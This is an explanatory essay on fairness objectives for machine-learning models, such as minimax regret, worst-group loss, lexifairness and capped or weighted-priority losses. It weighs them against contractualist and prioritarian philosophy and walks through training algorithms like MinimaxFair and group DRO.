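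Agarwal and Zhang were concerned with the different populations a model might be used on after its release, but the mathematics also applies to social groups. In their example, a model must predict one number for two populations, and the loss is the squared error. The true value is always 0.1 in the first population. In the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best prediction, 0.5, has an average loss of 0.25. If the only choices are 0.3 and 0.6, the worst-group objective selects 0.6 because its highest loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Minimax regret selects 0.3, because regret measures how much more a population loses than it would under the better choice for it. The highest regret is 0.03 for 0.3, in the second population, and 0.21 for 0.6, in the first. If the model could predict any number, the worst-group objective would select 0.5, the best prediction for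 the second population, and minimax regret would select 0.3, halfway between the best predictions for the two populations.

They also prove a guarantee for models trained on a limited amount of data:

> regret of the trained model for any group ≤ the smallest possible largest regret + an error term

As with the limit that Diana and colleagues proved, the error term depends mainly on how many people in the data are from the smallest group. If Q minimizes the largest regret of any group, Group 2's loss will be at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, plus the error term. The corresponding guarantee for the worst-group objective is only that Group 2's loss will be at most 0.30, plus a similar error term.

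The training method first finds the best model for each group separately, to establish L*. It then trains repeatedly on all the data, giving more weight after each round to groups with high regret. A second version divides each group's regret by an estimate of its statistical uncertainty, so that a small group's uncertainty doesn't loosen the guarantee for a large one. With plenty of data, this divides the regret of a group with 1 per cent of the people by about 10, and the regret of a group with 90 per cent by about 1.05. This scaling does no harm if one model is best for every group. If the groups need different models, a small regret for the majority can outweigh a much larger one for the minority, which reintroduces the influence of group size that the objective was meant to remove.

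### Matching the best model for every group

Minimax regret makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, but the result may still be large. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, set a stricter goal, that one predictor should do nearly as well for every group as the best model for that group:

> for every group g: L(m, g) ≤ L*(g) + ε, where ε is a small tolerance

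"Agnostic" means they don't assume that any model in the comparison class is good, and PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees of this kind. They identify the loss functions for which such a predictor must exist, under natural conditions, and construct a learning method for them. The amount of data the method needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

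This is possible even when two groups need different answers, provided the predictor can tell the groups apart from its input. A recogniser that detected a speaker's accent could use Model A for the majority and Model B for the minority. Both groups would then have their lowest available average loss, and ε could be zero. But the tenth speaker would still have a loss of 0.70, when she could have had 0.30 under C. The guarantee protects her only if the list of groups includes one small enough for her loss to noticeably affect its average.

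Later research has extended both approaches. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) concerns ways to minimise the largest regret (or "excess risk") with less computation. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (2023) studies the harder problem of models that must keep working when someone tampers with their inputs. It uses a weaker benchmark than Rothblum and Yona's, and one of its guarantees puts the same upper limit on every group's loss. Such a guarantee can hold even when a group's loss is far above what it could have been, as Group 2's is under Model P.

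### The three recognisers by shortfall

If the developer must release A, B or C to everybody, the lowest available loss is 0.05 for each majority speaker, 0.20 for nine of the minority speakers and 0.30 for the tenth. Each person's shortfall is their loss minus their lowest available loss.

| Shortfall | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 majority speakers | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
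| Each of the other nine minority speakers | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The tenth minority speaker | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Largest for any person | 0.20 | 0.40 | **0.10** |
| Largest for either accent group's average | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.10** |

The largest shortfall is smallest under C, whether we compare persons or group averages. The worst-group objective selected B for the same two accent groups, so measuring shortfalls instead of losses changes the outcome in the tenth speaker's favour. However, comparing group averages helps her only by coincidence, because it rules out B on account of each majority speaker's shortfall of 0.15, not hers. If B gave the majority a loss of 0.12 instead of 0.20, the largest group shortfall under B would be 0.07 and the rule would select B, although her own shortfall would still be 0.40, because the rule still aggregates within groups.

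Otsuka argues that being left with one's worst option strengthens a complaint, and that having escaped something worse weakens it. In his example, a government must build an airport either south-west or south-east of a city. People near the chosen site will suffer severely, and people near the other site moderately. People due south, between the sites, will suffer moderately either way. If the government builds in the south-west, the people in the south-east and those due south suffer equally, but Otsuka thinks the south-easterners have a weaker complaint because they could easily have had the airport next door. Applied to the recognisers, his argument also favours C, because C is nobody's worst option. A is the worst option for nine minority speakers, and B is the worst for the tenth and the whole majority.

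### Which alternatives count

C wins the person-by-person comparison of shortfalls only if B is available, even though B does worst in that comparison. Without B, the lowest loss available to the nine minority speakers would be 0.30, so their shortfall under A would be 0.10 instead of 0.20. A and C would then tie, because the largest shortfall under each would be 0.10.

Counting each person's level of benefit as well as their loss breaks the tie. If a person's benefit is the share of words the system gets right, Voorhoeve's square-root formula gives each minority speaker a complaint of √0.70 − √0.60 = 0.062 against A and each majority speaker a complaint of √0.95 − √0.85 = 0.053 against C. C wins because the same loss of ten words in a hundred matters more to someone the system already serves badly.

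Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which an extreme alternative leads minimax regret to a poor choice. The table uses 0.51 for a loss that they describe as slightly above 0.5.

| | Group 1's loss | Group 2's loss | Largest shortfall | Largest shortfall without H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model H | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | |
| Model J | 0.50 | 0.90 | **0.50** | 0.50 |
| Model K | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | **0.01** |

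K is the sensible choice, and the worst-group objective selects it. Minimax regret selects J, which lowers Group 1's loss by 0.01 compared with K but raises Group 2's by 0.50. It selects J because H would give Group 1 a loss of zero, which makes Group 1's shortfall large under both J and K. Removing H from the list changes the minimax regret choice to K, even though nobody would have released H.

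Otsuka would leave out such alternatives because he holds that we should ignore manifestly unreasonable options when we assess complaints. That seems right for H, which fails everyone in Group 2. But the best model for one group is often poor for the others, so a developer who applied this rule freely could leave large shortfalls uncounted.

Pairwise comparisons based on shortfalls can also form a cycle. Voorhoeve discusses three options, here called 1, 2 and 3, that give Ann, Bob and Charlize the following amounts of well-being, already adjusted for how badly off they are.

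| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Bob | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Charlize | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Between Options 1 and 2, the larger complaint is Bob's 2.5 against Option 1, so Option 2 is better. Between Options 2 and 3, the larger is Charlize's 2 against Option 2, so Option 3 is better. But between Options 3 and 1, the larger is Ann's 3.5 against Option 3, so Option 1 is better. A company that kept comparing its current model with one rival at a time in this way could cycle through the same models forever.

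Voorhoeve doesn't regard this as irrational. If losses matter, choosing between Options 1 and 2 is different from choosing between Options 1 and 3. But a developer then has to assess all the available models together instead of eliminating them in pairs. If we measure how far each person falls short of their best outcome among the three options, Option 2 wins because its largest shortfall, 2, is the smallest.

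### When past neglect lowers the standard

A more serious objection is that the formula for regret treats a group's best available loss as unavoidable, even if the developer could have reduced it. In the example with P and Q, Group 1's 0.30 might reflect noise that nobody could remove, or it might be high because the developer never paid for decent recordings of that group. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, lists several causes of poor predictions, including measurement errors, missing variables and bias in past decisions. A developer can often do something about these.

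Under that formula, a developer who has neglected a group can report a small shortfall for it. In the extreme case, a company that trains only one model has no alternatives on its list, so everyone's shortfall is zero. The worst-group objective avoids this defect because it counts Group 1's loss as 0.30 whatever the cause.

The remedy is to measure each group's shortfall from the best loss the developer could have achieved for it, including with models it has not trained. If better recordings would have brought Group 1's best loss down to 0.08, its shortfall would be 0.22 under P and 0.24 under Q, while Group 2's would still be 0.20 and 0.01. The largest shortfall would then be smaller under P, so minimizing it would favor P instead of Q.

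This wider comparison is closer to Scanlon's method, which compares principles. A speaker from Group 1 could object to any principle that lets developers release products without collecting recordings of people like her. Other people could object to the cost of collecting them, and we would have to compare the two complaints. The developer would have to estimate how much the product would improve with better data, which is harder than getting a test result. Recording a few dozen more speakers and retraining the model would give a rough estimate.

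### When everyone's position gets worse

Voorhoeve argues against counting losses mainly with a case where doing so makes every position worse. On a circular island, 900 people have a disease that does equal damage every day. A treatment stops the disease but can't undo the harm already done, and the doctors can reach only one person a day. If they take the first road, they treat Patient 1 on day 1, Patient 2 on day 2 and so on, up to Patient 900 on day 900. If they take the second road, they treat Patient 900 on day 2 and everybody else two days later than on the first road.

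Patient 900 loses 898 days if we take the first road, whereas nobody else loses more than two if we take the second. Under the Complaint Model, we should therefore take the second road. But waiting times run from 1 to 900 days on the first road and from 2 to 901 on the second, so the person in each place in the order of treatment waits one day longer on the second road than whoever would have had that place on the first. Voorhoeve thinks we should take the first road, and concludes that the Complaint Model is mistaken.

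If the second road were a day shorter, the waiting times would run from 1 to 900 days on both roads and only the order would differ, as in the escalator case. Voorhoeve reports that the people he discussed this case with disagreed, and that he was unsure himself. He then imagines that Patient 1's illness progresses twice as fast after the first day. The second road now makes one position slightly worse and none better, and he thinks this is enough to rule it out. Parfit drew the same conclusion from a similar case in 2003. Voorhoeve asks why a loss of 899 days should have been decisive before if such a small change can outweigh it.

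In the 2017 paper, Otsuka gives weight both to personal complaints and to how good the overall distribution is. This doesn't fully explain when one should take priority over the other, but it seems better than ignoring losses. The objection also doesn't apply to Model C. If we list everyone's losses from highest to lowest, C is better than B for the worst-off person (0.30 compared with 0.70), worse for the next nine and better for the other 90, so neither model is worse at every position. A developer who wants to use shortfalls can check for the island problem by comparing the lists this way and rejecting any model that is worse than another at some positions and better at none.

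### Whether prediction loss measures a harm

Losses and shortfalls both depend on a measure chosen by the developer, which may not capture anything a person could complain about. A common choice is the share of wrong answers, which treats false alarms and missed cases alike. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are tested for a dangerous disease, and 100 people in each group have it. In Group 1, the test misses 40 ill people and raises no false alarms, for an error rate of 0.04. In Group 2, it misses five ill people and raises 45 false alarms, for an error rate of 0.05.

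The worst-group objective would prioritise Group 2. But a false alarm may mean only a second test and an anxious week, while a missed case may mean death. If we count a missed case as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, Group 1's total harm is 40 × 20 = 800 and Group 2's is 5 × 20 + 45 = 145. The developer can build that weight into the loss, and the objective will then prioritise Group 1. The individualist restriction excludes even the weighted average, because that average adds up different people's harms. The largest complaint comes from a single person with an undetected illness, and both groups contain such people.

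A weight isn't enough when the two kinds of error fall on different people. Baumann cites ProPublica's finding that COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. A defendant who goes to jail because of a false alarm has a serious complaint, but one wrongly labelled low-risk goes free and has none. Training still counts both errors as the defendant's loss. If most of a group's errors were missed reoffenders, a worst-group objective could lower that group's loss by sending more of its members to jail.

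Many training losses also measure how confident a model is. A common one is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. It falls from 0.51 to 0.11 when that probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If a lender approves every applicant whose predicted probability of repayment is above 0.5, an applicant who would repay gets the loan at either probability, so the lower loss makes no difference to her.

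Conversely, a person can have a complaint even when her loss is zero, if the model accurately predicts the wrong thing. Baumann describes a widely used health-care algorithm that was meant to find patients who needed extra support, but used the cost of their care as a measure of need. It favoured white patients over black patients, and fewer black patients got the support they needed. If a model predicted the cost of a patient's care exactly, her loss and shortfall would both be zero, but she could still go without treatment. To find her complaint, the developer would have to measure how ill she was and what care she received.

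## Setting how much others may lose for the worst off

A worst-group objective puts no limit on how much other groups may lose to help the worst-served group, as long as none of them becomes the new worst. For example, it selected Model P over Model Q, although P made two fewer errors per hundred words for Group 1 and nineteen more for Group 2. It would still have selected P if P had made only one fewer error per million words for Group 1.

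Scanlon's restriction doesn't require this. It stops us from adding up many people's small complaints, but one member of Group 2 who loses nineteen words in a hundred has a sizeable complaint of her own. Parfit quotes Scanlon as holding that being worse off strengthens a person's claim to help, but a claim strengthened in this way can still lose to a much larger one. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne explain in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* that Scanlon and the philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed comparing complaints to avoid giving the worse off priority no matter how little they gain.

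A developer might therefore want an objective that meets two modest conditions, which are surprisingly hard to satisfy together. Trivial gains to many well-served people should not outweigh a serious loss to the worst off, and a trivial gain to the worst off should not outweigh large losses to everyone else.

### Why ruling out trivial gains leads to maximin

The economists Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, proved that anyone who accepts the first condition and a few standard assumptions has to give up the second. The version they wrote with Vallentyne, a philosopher, concerns rankings of outcomes, where an outcome is a list of how much benefit each person gets. It uses five conditions:

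- **Minimal non-aggregative priority:** for any gain to a worst-off person, there is a loss so small that the change is an improvement even if every best-off person bears that loss, however many of them there are. (The best off must remain best off, and the person who gains must not join them.)
- **Minimal aggregation:** if one person loses a small enough amount and everyone else gains a large enough amount, the change is an improvement.
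- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone has more in one outcome than in another, it is the better outcome.
- **Replication invariance:** replacing each person with the same number of identical copies doesn't alter the ranking.
- **Acyclicity:** if each outcome in a chain is better than the next, the last is not better than the first.

No ranking satisfies all five conditions. Ranking by the average violates the first, because enough tiny losses outweigh any gain. Leximin, which helps the worst off first, then the second worst off, and so on, violates the second.

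The conflict remains even if the conditions are much weaker. Fleurbaey and colleagues drop weak Pareto, apply the aggregation condition only above some population size, and apply the priority condition only when the worst off are very poor and the best off very rich. They illustrate the proof with made-up thresholds. Suppose it is an improvement when someone with less than 10 units gains at least 2 and people with more than 80 lose at most 1 each. Suppose it is also an improvement, in a population of at least five, when one person loses less than 5 and everyone else gains at least 50. The contradiction then takes four steps:

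1. Start with 100 poor people who have 0 and 400 rich people who have 200. Raise one poor person to 3 and take 1 from each rich person. By the priority condition, this is an improvement.
2. Do the same for each of the other 99 poor people in turn. The poor now have 3 each and the rich have 100 each. Every step was an improvement, so by acyclicity the starting point is not better than the end.
3. Now consider five people. In one outcome, one person has 3 and four have 100. In another, one has 0 and four have 200. By the aggregation condition the second is better, because one person loses 3 and four people gain 100.
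4. Replace each of the five with 100 copies. By replication invariance, the second outcome is still better. But it is now the starting point of step 1, and the first outcome is the end of step 2, so the starting point is better than the end after all.

Different thresholds would change only the number of people and steps. A ban on trivial gains to the many leads to maximin because anyone who keeps the priority condition, replication invariance and acyclicity has to reject step 3 and allow that raising one person from 0 to 3 can justify taking 100 from each of four others.

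A developer could do the same thing through a series of software updates. Suppose 100 badly served speakers each have a loss of 0.50 and 400 others each have a loss of 0.02. Each of 100 updates lowers a different badly served speaker's loss by 0.03 and raises the loss of all 400 others by 0.002, or two words in a thousand. Each update looks easy to defend. By the end, the loss of each of the 400 has risen from 0.02 to 0.22, an elevenfold increase, while the loss of each of the 100 has fallen from 0.50 to 0.47, or three words in a hundred.

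The sequence can continue this long because the gains go to 100 different people, while the losses keep falling on the same 400. A contractualist would add up each rich person's losses, which the restriction allows within one life, and compare that person's total loss of 100 with a poor person's gain of 3. Pairwise comparison therefore favours every step but also favours the starting point over the end. It meets all the conditions except acyclicity. Measuring shortfalls from the best available option avoids such cycles, but removing an option can then change the choice, as it did with Model H. Fleurbaey and colleagues disagreed about whether this dependence on the available options is tolerable.

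### Attempts to keep both conditions

Most people seem to want both conditions. In a questionnaire experiment with participants in Britain and Norway, a majority rejected both absolute priority for the worst off and sacrificing the worst off for small benefits to many. The questions were about people with incomes of £10,000 and £50,000 a year. Some participants commented that £1 hardly matters to someone on £50,000, and others that a loss of £1 isn't very heavy when 100 people gain £100 each. Both comments are sensible, but the theorem means that people who accept both conditions can form a consistent ranking only by giving up one of the other conditions.

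The easiest one to give up, mathematically, is replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the remaining conditions are compatible under a rule called the geometric Gini. It gives the best-off person's benefit a weight of 1, the next person's 2, the next 4 and so on, and adds up the results. Among three people, the worst off has a weight of 4 and the other two have 3 between them, so a gain to the worst off outweighs an equal loss to everyone else. But the ranking can change when the population doubles:

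| Population | Equal outcome | Unequal outcome | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 5, 5: 2×5 + 1×5 = 15 | 3, 10: 2×3 + 1×10 = **16** | Unequal |
| Four people | 5, 5, 5, 5: (8+4+2+1)×5 = **75** | 3, 3, 10, 10: 8×3 + 4×3 + 2×10 + 1×10 = 66 | Equal |

Fleurbaey and colleagues suggest, as a possible defence, that inequality may be more alarming in a large population because more people suffer from it, but they still find replication invariance compelling. A developer has a practical reason to agree, because under the geometric Gini, testing the same two models on twice as many people of the same kinds could reverse the choice between them. The average and the worst-group objective don't have this problem, but a worst-share objective that counts a fixed number of people does. With 100 speakers, an objective that counts the worst-served ten selects Model B from the three recognisers. If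 there were two of every speaker, the worst-served ten would be copies of only five of the original people, and B would tie with C.

Rules of this type also become extreme in large populations. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, considers a gentler version in which each person's weight is only about 1 per cent lower than that of the next worse-off person, and benefits count by their square roots. In a population of a million, this version ranks an outcome in which everybody has 100 above one in which one person has 90, 999 people have 100 and the other 999,000 have 300.

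Sakamoto separates two ways of saying that "enough" people gain. If it means a fixed number, such as a thousand people, the aggregation and priority conditions conflict even without replication invariance. If it means a fixed proportion of the population, they are compatible once we drop replication invariance. Sakamoto proposes a rule that combines the average with an extra penalty for poverty:

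> value = (1 − w) × average benefit − w × total shortfall below a poverty line

The weight w depends on the size of the population. Sakamoto admits that this rule can still sacrifice one person for the rest. Suppose w is 0.2, the poverty line is 0 and the population is very large. If one person has −100 and everyone else has 200, the value is about 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 100 = 140. If that person has 0 and everyone else has 100, the value is about 80. The rule therefore lets large gains to the many outweigh a loss to the worst off, though not small gains.

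### When numbers should count

Parfit responds by letting benefits to different people add up. He imagines Jack and some other people, all aged 25, with life-shortening conditions. Without treatment, Jack will die at 30 and the others at 70. We can give Jack 40 more years or give each of the others five. Pairwise comparison favours Jack however many others there are. Parfit finds favouring Jack fairly plausible when there are twenty or so others, but too extreme when there are very many.

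In the second case, everyone will die at 30 without treatment. We can give Jack alone 40 more years, or give Jack and all the others five more years each. Jack would lose 35 years if we treated everyone, and nobody else would lose more than five if we treated only him, so pairwise comparison still favours treating only Jack, even against a million others. Parfit calls this conclusion clearly false. The restriction rules out helping many people who are as badly off as Jack and will be much worse off than him if we treat only him. Parfit would treat everyone even if there were only six or seven others.

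Maximin gives Parfit's answer in the second case, because the shortest life would then last 35 years instead of 30. But it would give the same answer if there were only one other patient, whose five years would outweigh Jack's 35. Parfit's own view lies between maximin and utilitarianism. He thinks utilitarians are right to let numbers count but wrong to ignore how benefits are distributed, and he would give people stronger claims the worse off they are.

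The restriction on its own also leaves a tie between the one swimmer and the five. Scanlon argued that numbers should break the tie because each extra person's presence has to make a difference. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or two, and a principle allows her to ignore the numbers. The second person in the larger group can object that the principle lets her decide as if he were not there, so his claim should break the tie.

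In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) finds three weaknesses in this reply. First, a weighted lottery would also let the extra person make a difference, for example by raising his group's chance of rescue from one half to two thirds. Second, the complaint is no stronger when the larger group has a billion members than when it has two. Third, Scanlon has to let several lesser harms combine to equal a greater one to explain why we should prevent a great many cases of paraplegia instead of one death, and headaches might then combine in the same way. Scanlon therefore suggested that only harms "relevant" to each other could combine, but he didn't say what made them relevant.

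Voorhoeve developed this idea into a theory of limited aggregation. On his account, a claim counts only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest claim on the other side, and we then compare the totals of the claims that count. My claim is close enough in strength to yours if I may put my own interest first when choosing between us. Zhang objects that this permission can depend on irrelevant facts. If many people had promised to give up their arms to save your life, they might not be permitted to favour themselves, but a third party should still take the loss of their arms into account.

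The philosopher Patrick Tomlin found a stranger problem. Suppose the claims of ten people facing moderate harm just barely outweigh the claim of one person facing major harm, so we should save the ten. We then add one person facing minor harm to the one's group, and a million people facing minor harm to the ten's group. Minor harm is relevant when weighed against moderate harm but not against major harm, so under Voorhoeve's rule the one minor claim counts and the million do not. We should now save the smaller group, according to the rule, although almost all the new claims were on the other side.

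Zhang tries to justify counting numbers from each individual's point of view. If a rescuer saves A instead of B and C, she treats A's life as important enough to let two others die. B can ask why she won't save him, when that would mean letting only one person die. He is complaining on his own behalf that he gets less consideration than A, and his complaint gets stronger as his group grows. People with headaches can't make the same complaint against saving a life, because Zhang holds that a headache is no reason at all to let someone die. This seems a better answer than Scanlon's, though it still relies on intuition about which harms are too small to count.

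Zhang's procedure also avoids Tomlin's problem, because it cancels the weakest relevant claims first and works up to the strongest. One of the million minor claims cancels the single one on the other side, the rest drop out, and the ten people still win. However, adding equal claims to both sides can reverse a decision. On its own, one major harm defeats a million minor ones. If we add fifteen moderate harms to each side, the million minor harms may cancel the fifteen on the opposing side, leaving the fifteen on their own side to outweigh the major harm. Zhang accepts this result because the people facing minor harm now have opponents to whom their claims are relevant.

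Limited aggregation can favour the majority in the recogniser example. By the square-root measure, each minority speaker has a complaint of 0.062 against Model A, and each majority speaker has a complaint of 0.053 against Model C. The strict test selects C. But complaints this close in size would be relevant to each other on any plausible account, so limited aggregation compares their totals. The majority's total is about 4.8 (90 × 0.053) and the minority's is 0.62 (10 × 0.062), which favours A. If C raised each majority speaker's loss only from 0.05 to 0.06, each would have a complaint of about 0.005. A developer who considered that too small to count against 0.062 would select C, however large the majority was.

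### Leximin for absolute priority

The strict pairwise view calls for minimising the largest personal shortfall. Someone who instead accepts absolute priority for the worst off should prefer leximin to plain maximin. If three groups have losses of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29 under one model, and 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 under another, maximin ranks the models equally, while leximin selects the second. Sakamoto's further argument for leximin is that, for populations of the same size, it is the only rule that treats people alike, favours any change that helps someone and harms nobody, respects replication invariance, and applies a strong ban on aggregation at every level of benefit.

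Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, apply leximin to group losses and call the result lexifairness:

> first, keep the models whose highest group loss is as low as possible
>
> among those, keep the models whose second-highest group loss is as low as possible
>
> continue through the remaining groups

Unlike a requirement of equal losses, this never calls for levelling down, a loss to some that benefits nobody.

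A very small error in the first step can greatly change the later ones. Suppose the developer can choose either of two models or a lottery between them. The first model gives three groups losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the second gives them 0.502, 0 and 0.5. Exact lexifairness selects the first model, because any chance of using the second would raise the first group's expected loss above 0.5. But if the developer misjudges the lowest possible worst-group loss as 0.501, an even lottery becomes acceptable, and the expected losses are 0.501, 0.25 and 0.25. An error of 0.001 therefore lowers the second group's expected loss by 0.25 and raises the third group's by the same amount.

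Diana and colleagues respond by changing what counts as approximately lexifair. A model now only has to satisfy the steps under some set of small allowances, rather than come close to the exact target at every step. They also replace limits on the second-highest loss with limits on the sum of the two highest, and likewise for lower ranks, because a lottery over models that each meet the original limits can exceed them. For example, if one model gives two groups losses of 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.5, the second-highest loss is 0 under either model but 0.25 under an even lottery between them. The sum is 0.5 in all three cases. When there are no allowances, both versions select the same models.

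Because lexifairness ranks group averages, it still selects Model B with accent groups. Leximin applied to individual speakers selects C.

### A cap for a guaranteed minimum

Some people think everyone is entitled to an adequate level of service, but that a developer may serve the greatest number above that level. They can set a cap on each group's loss and minimise the average beneath it:

> capped objective: min over models m of L(m), subject to L(m, g) ≤ c for every group g

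The choice of recogniser then depends on the cap, c:

| Cap on each accent group's loss | Models that meet it | Lowest average among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | A, B and C | A |
| 0.30 | B and C | C |
| 0.25 | B | B |

No model meets a cap below 0.25. Diana and colleagues note that earlier work on minimax fairness chose the model with the lowest overall error among those with the lowest worst-group error, which amounts to setting the cap as low as possible. But a slightly looser cap can spare other people a great deal. In the straight-line example from the Stanford notes, the choice of slope gives the following squared errors:

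| Cap | Slope | Smaller group's loss | Larger group's loss | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 | 21 | 0.35 | 7.3 |
| 18 | 1.32 | 18 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 1.47 | 16 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| 14.6 (the lowest possible) | 1.58 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

The first reduction of 3 in the smaller group's loss raises the larger group's loss by about 4, and the last reduction of 1.4 raises it by 5. A developer can use such a table to see how much the larger group loses with each further reduction, whereas the worst-group objective simply selects the last row.

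If the developer applies the cap to individual speakers instead of group averages, a cap of 0.40 selects A and a cap of 0.30 selects C. An individual cap never selects B, because any cap that allows the tenth speaker's loss of 0.70 under B also allows A, which has a lower average loss.

Fleurbaey and colleagues show that a similar view avoids the conclusion of their theorem. The view ranks outcomes first by the total shortfall below a poverty line, and uses benefits above the line only to break ties. Using this view means giving up the idea that large gains above the line can outweigh a small loss below it, so a tiny gain to one person just below the line can justify bringing everyone else down to the line. A cap has the same drawback. With a cap of 0.30, a developer would have to reject a model with a loss of 0.301 for the minority and 0 for everyone else, and accept one with a loss of 0.30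 for everybody.

When no model meets the cap, the developer can minimise the total amount by which people's losses exceed it. But this adds up complaints among the badly served. With an individual cap of 0.25, the total excess is 1.5 under A, 0.45 under B and 0.5 under C, so B is chosen and the tenth speaker loses out again. Fleurbaey and colleagues give deeper shortfalls more weight. If we convert losses to the share of words the system gets right and take square roots before measuring the shortfalls, the totals are 0.32 under B and 0.29 under C, so C is narrowly better.

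The developer should base the cap on something independent of the models, such as the error rate at which people can no longer use dictation for their work, and fix it before comparing models. Otherwise, anyone who wants to release A can declare that a loss of 0.40 is adequate.

### Weighted priority for people who think numbers always count

Parfit's view fits an objective that adds up everyone's losses but makes high losses count for more. A simple version raises each loss to a power p:

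> weighted-priority objective: min over models m of [ mean over i of L(m, i)^p ], with p greater than 1

When p is 2, the totals over the 100 speakers are 1.83 under A, 4.45 under B and 2.93 under C, so the objective selects A. When p is 3, the totals are 0.65, 1.14 and 0.57, so it selects C. The power p has the same role as λ in the tilted objective, and raising it brings the result closer to maximin.

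This objective handles Parfit's second case well, because helping many equally badly off people counts for more than helping one of them. It also ranks models consistently and gives the same answer when every group doubles in size. But it violates the priority condition at every finite power, since a large enough majority can always outweigh the worst off. When p is 3, the objective selects Model A again once there are 114 majority speakers to ten minority speakers. With 9,000 majority speakers, the developer would have to raise p to 8 to keep selecting C.

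## Training the model and testing it on new people

A developer choosing among three recognisers can find the one with the lowest worst-group loss by reading down a column of a table. In real training, there are far too many possible models to list, so the developer needs an algorithm to search them. The losses that guide the search are measured on people in the training data, but most complaints will come from people who use the finished model later. A method that succeeds completely on the training data can therefore still fail the group it was meant to help.

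### A learner and a regulator

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, proposed minimax fairness between social groups and a way to train for it. They also required that no group's loss could fall further without another group's rising. Diana and colleagues built on their work with an algorithm called MinimaxFair, and proved that it converges to the lowest possible worst-group loss. It has two parts, a learner that chooses models and a regulator that sets a weight for each group:

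> start: weight(g) = group g's share of the people
>
> learner: choose the model m with the lowest Σ weight(g) × L(m, g)
>
> regulator: multiply each weight(g) by exp(η × L(m, g))
>
> repeat the last two steps T times, then return all T models, each with probability 1/T

The step size η controls how fast the weights change. The table shows the first rounds for the three recognisers and the two accent groups, with a large step size of 4.

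| Round | Majority's weight | Minority's weight | Minority's share of the weight | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% | A |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 31% | A |
| 3 | 1.34 | 2.45 | 65% | B |

In round 1 the learner selects A, as average-loss training would. Under A the majority has a loss of 0.05 and the minority 0.40, so the regulator multiplies the majority's weight by exp(4 × 0.05) = 1.22 and the minority's by exp(4 × 0.40) = 4.95. In round 2 the minority still has less than half of the total weight, so A still has the lowest weighted loss and the learner selects it again. The same multiplication then raises the minority's share above one half, and the learner switches to B in round 3. The minority still has the higher loss under B, so its share keeps growing and the learner never switches back. After 100 rounds, the algorithm returns a lottery that selects A with probability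 0.02 and B with probability 0.98. The minority's expected loss is then 0.253, close to its loss of 0.25 under B.

For K groups and losses between 0 and 1, the worst group's expected loss comes within ε of the lowest possible value after this many rounds:

> T = ln(K) / (2ε²)

With an ε of 0.01, that is about 3,470 rounds for two groups and about 39,300 for the 2,592 groups in the European audit example.

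The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model for the current weights every time. The learner can do this exactly for linear regression with squared error. Nobody has an efficient way to do it for yes-or-no errors, so Diana and colleagues train on a smoother loss instead and regard the algorithm as a principled rule of thumb in such cases.

### The version with a cap

A developer who prefers a cap on each group's loss can use their second algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed. Each group's weight is now its share of the people plus an extra amount, which starts at zero and changes after every round:

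> extra(g) becomes max( extra(g) + η × (L(m, g) − c), 0 )

A group's extra weight grows while its loss is above the cap, c, and shrinks while its loss is below. Suppose the cap is 0.30 and the step is 5. The learner starts with A. The minority's loss under A is 0.10 above the cap, so its extra weight grows by 0.5 per round. Once the learner switches to B, the minority's loss is 0.05 below the cap, and its extra weight shrinks by 0.25 per round. The learner soon repeats a cycle of one round of A and two of B. Over many rounds, the minority's average loss is (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.30, which equals the cap, and the majority's is 0.15.

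Those are also the two groups' losses under Model C, so the algorithm does not favor C over the lottery. The tenth speaker has reason to prefer C, because her expected loss under the lottery is (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.60, twice her loss under C.

The guarantee for this version is much weaker because it requires (1/ε² + 2K)² / (4ε²) rounds. For two groups and an ε of 0.1, that comes to 270,400, compared with 35 for MinimaxFair. A developer would have to stop when the losses level off and check that they meet the cap.

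### Updating the weights after each example

MinimaxFair fits a new model in every round. That takes very little time for a straight line, but fitting a large neural network thousands of times would be far too expensive. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, designed a version of group DRO that changes the weights and the model together, during a single training run. Each step has three parts:

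1. Pick a group at random, with the same chance for every group, and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight, q(g), by exp(η × the loss on the example), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to q(g).

If two groups start with equal weights and the step size is 0.01, an example with a loss of 0.40 raises its group's weight from 0.500 to about 0.501. A group with consistently higher losses gradually gains weight, so its examples change the model more. The researchers found that training this way took less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

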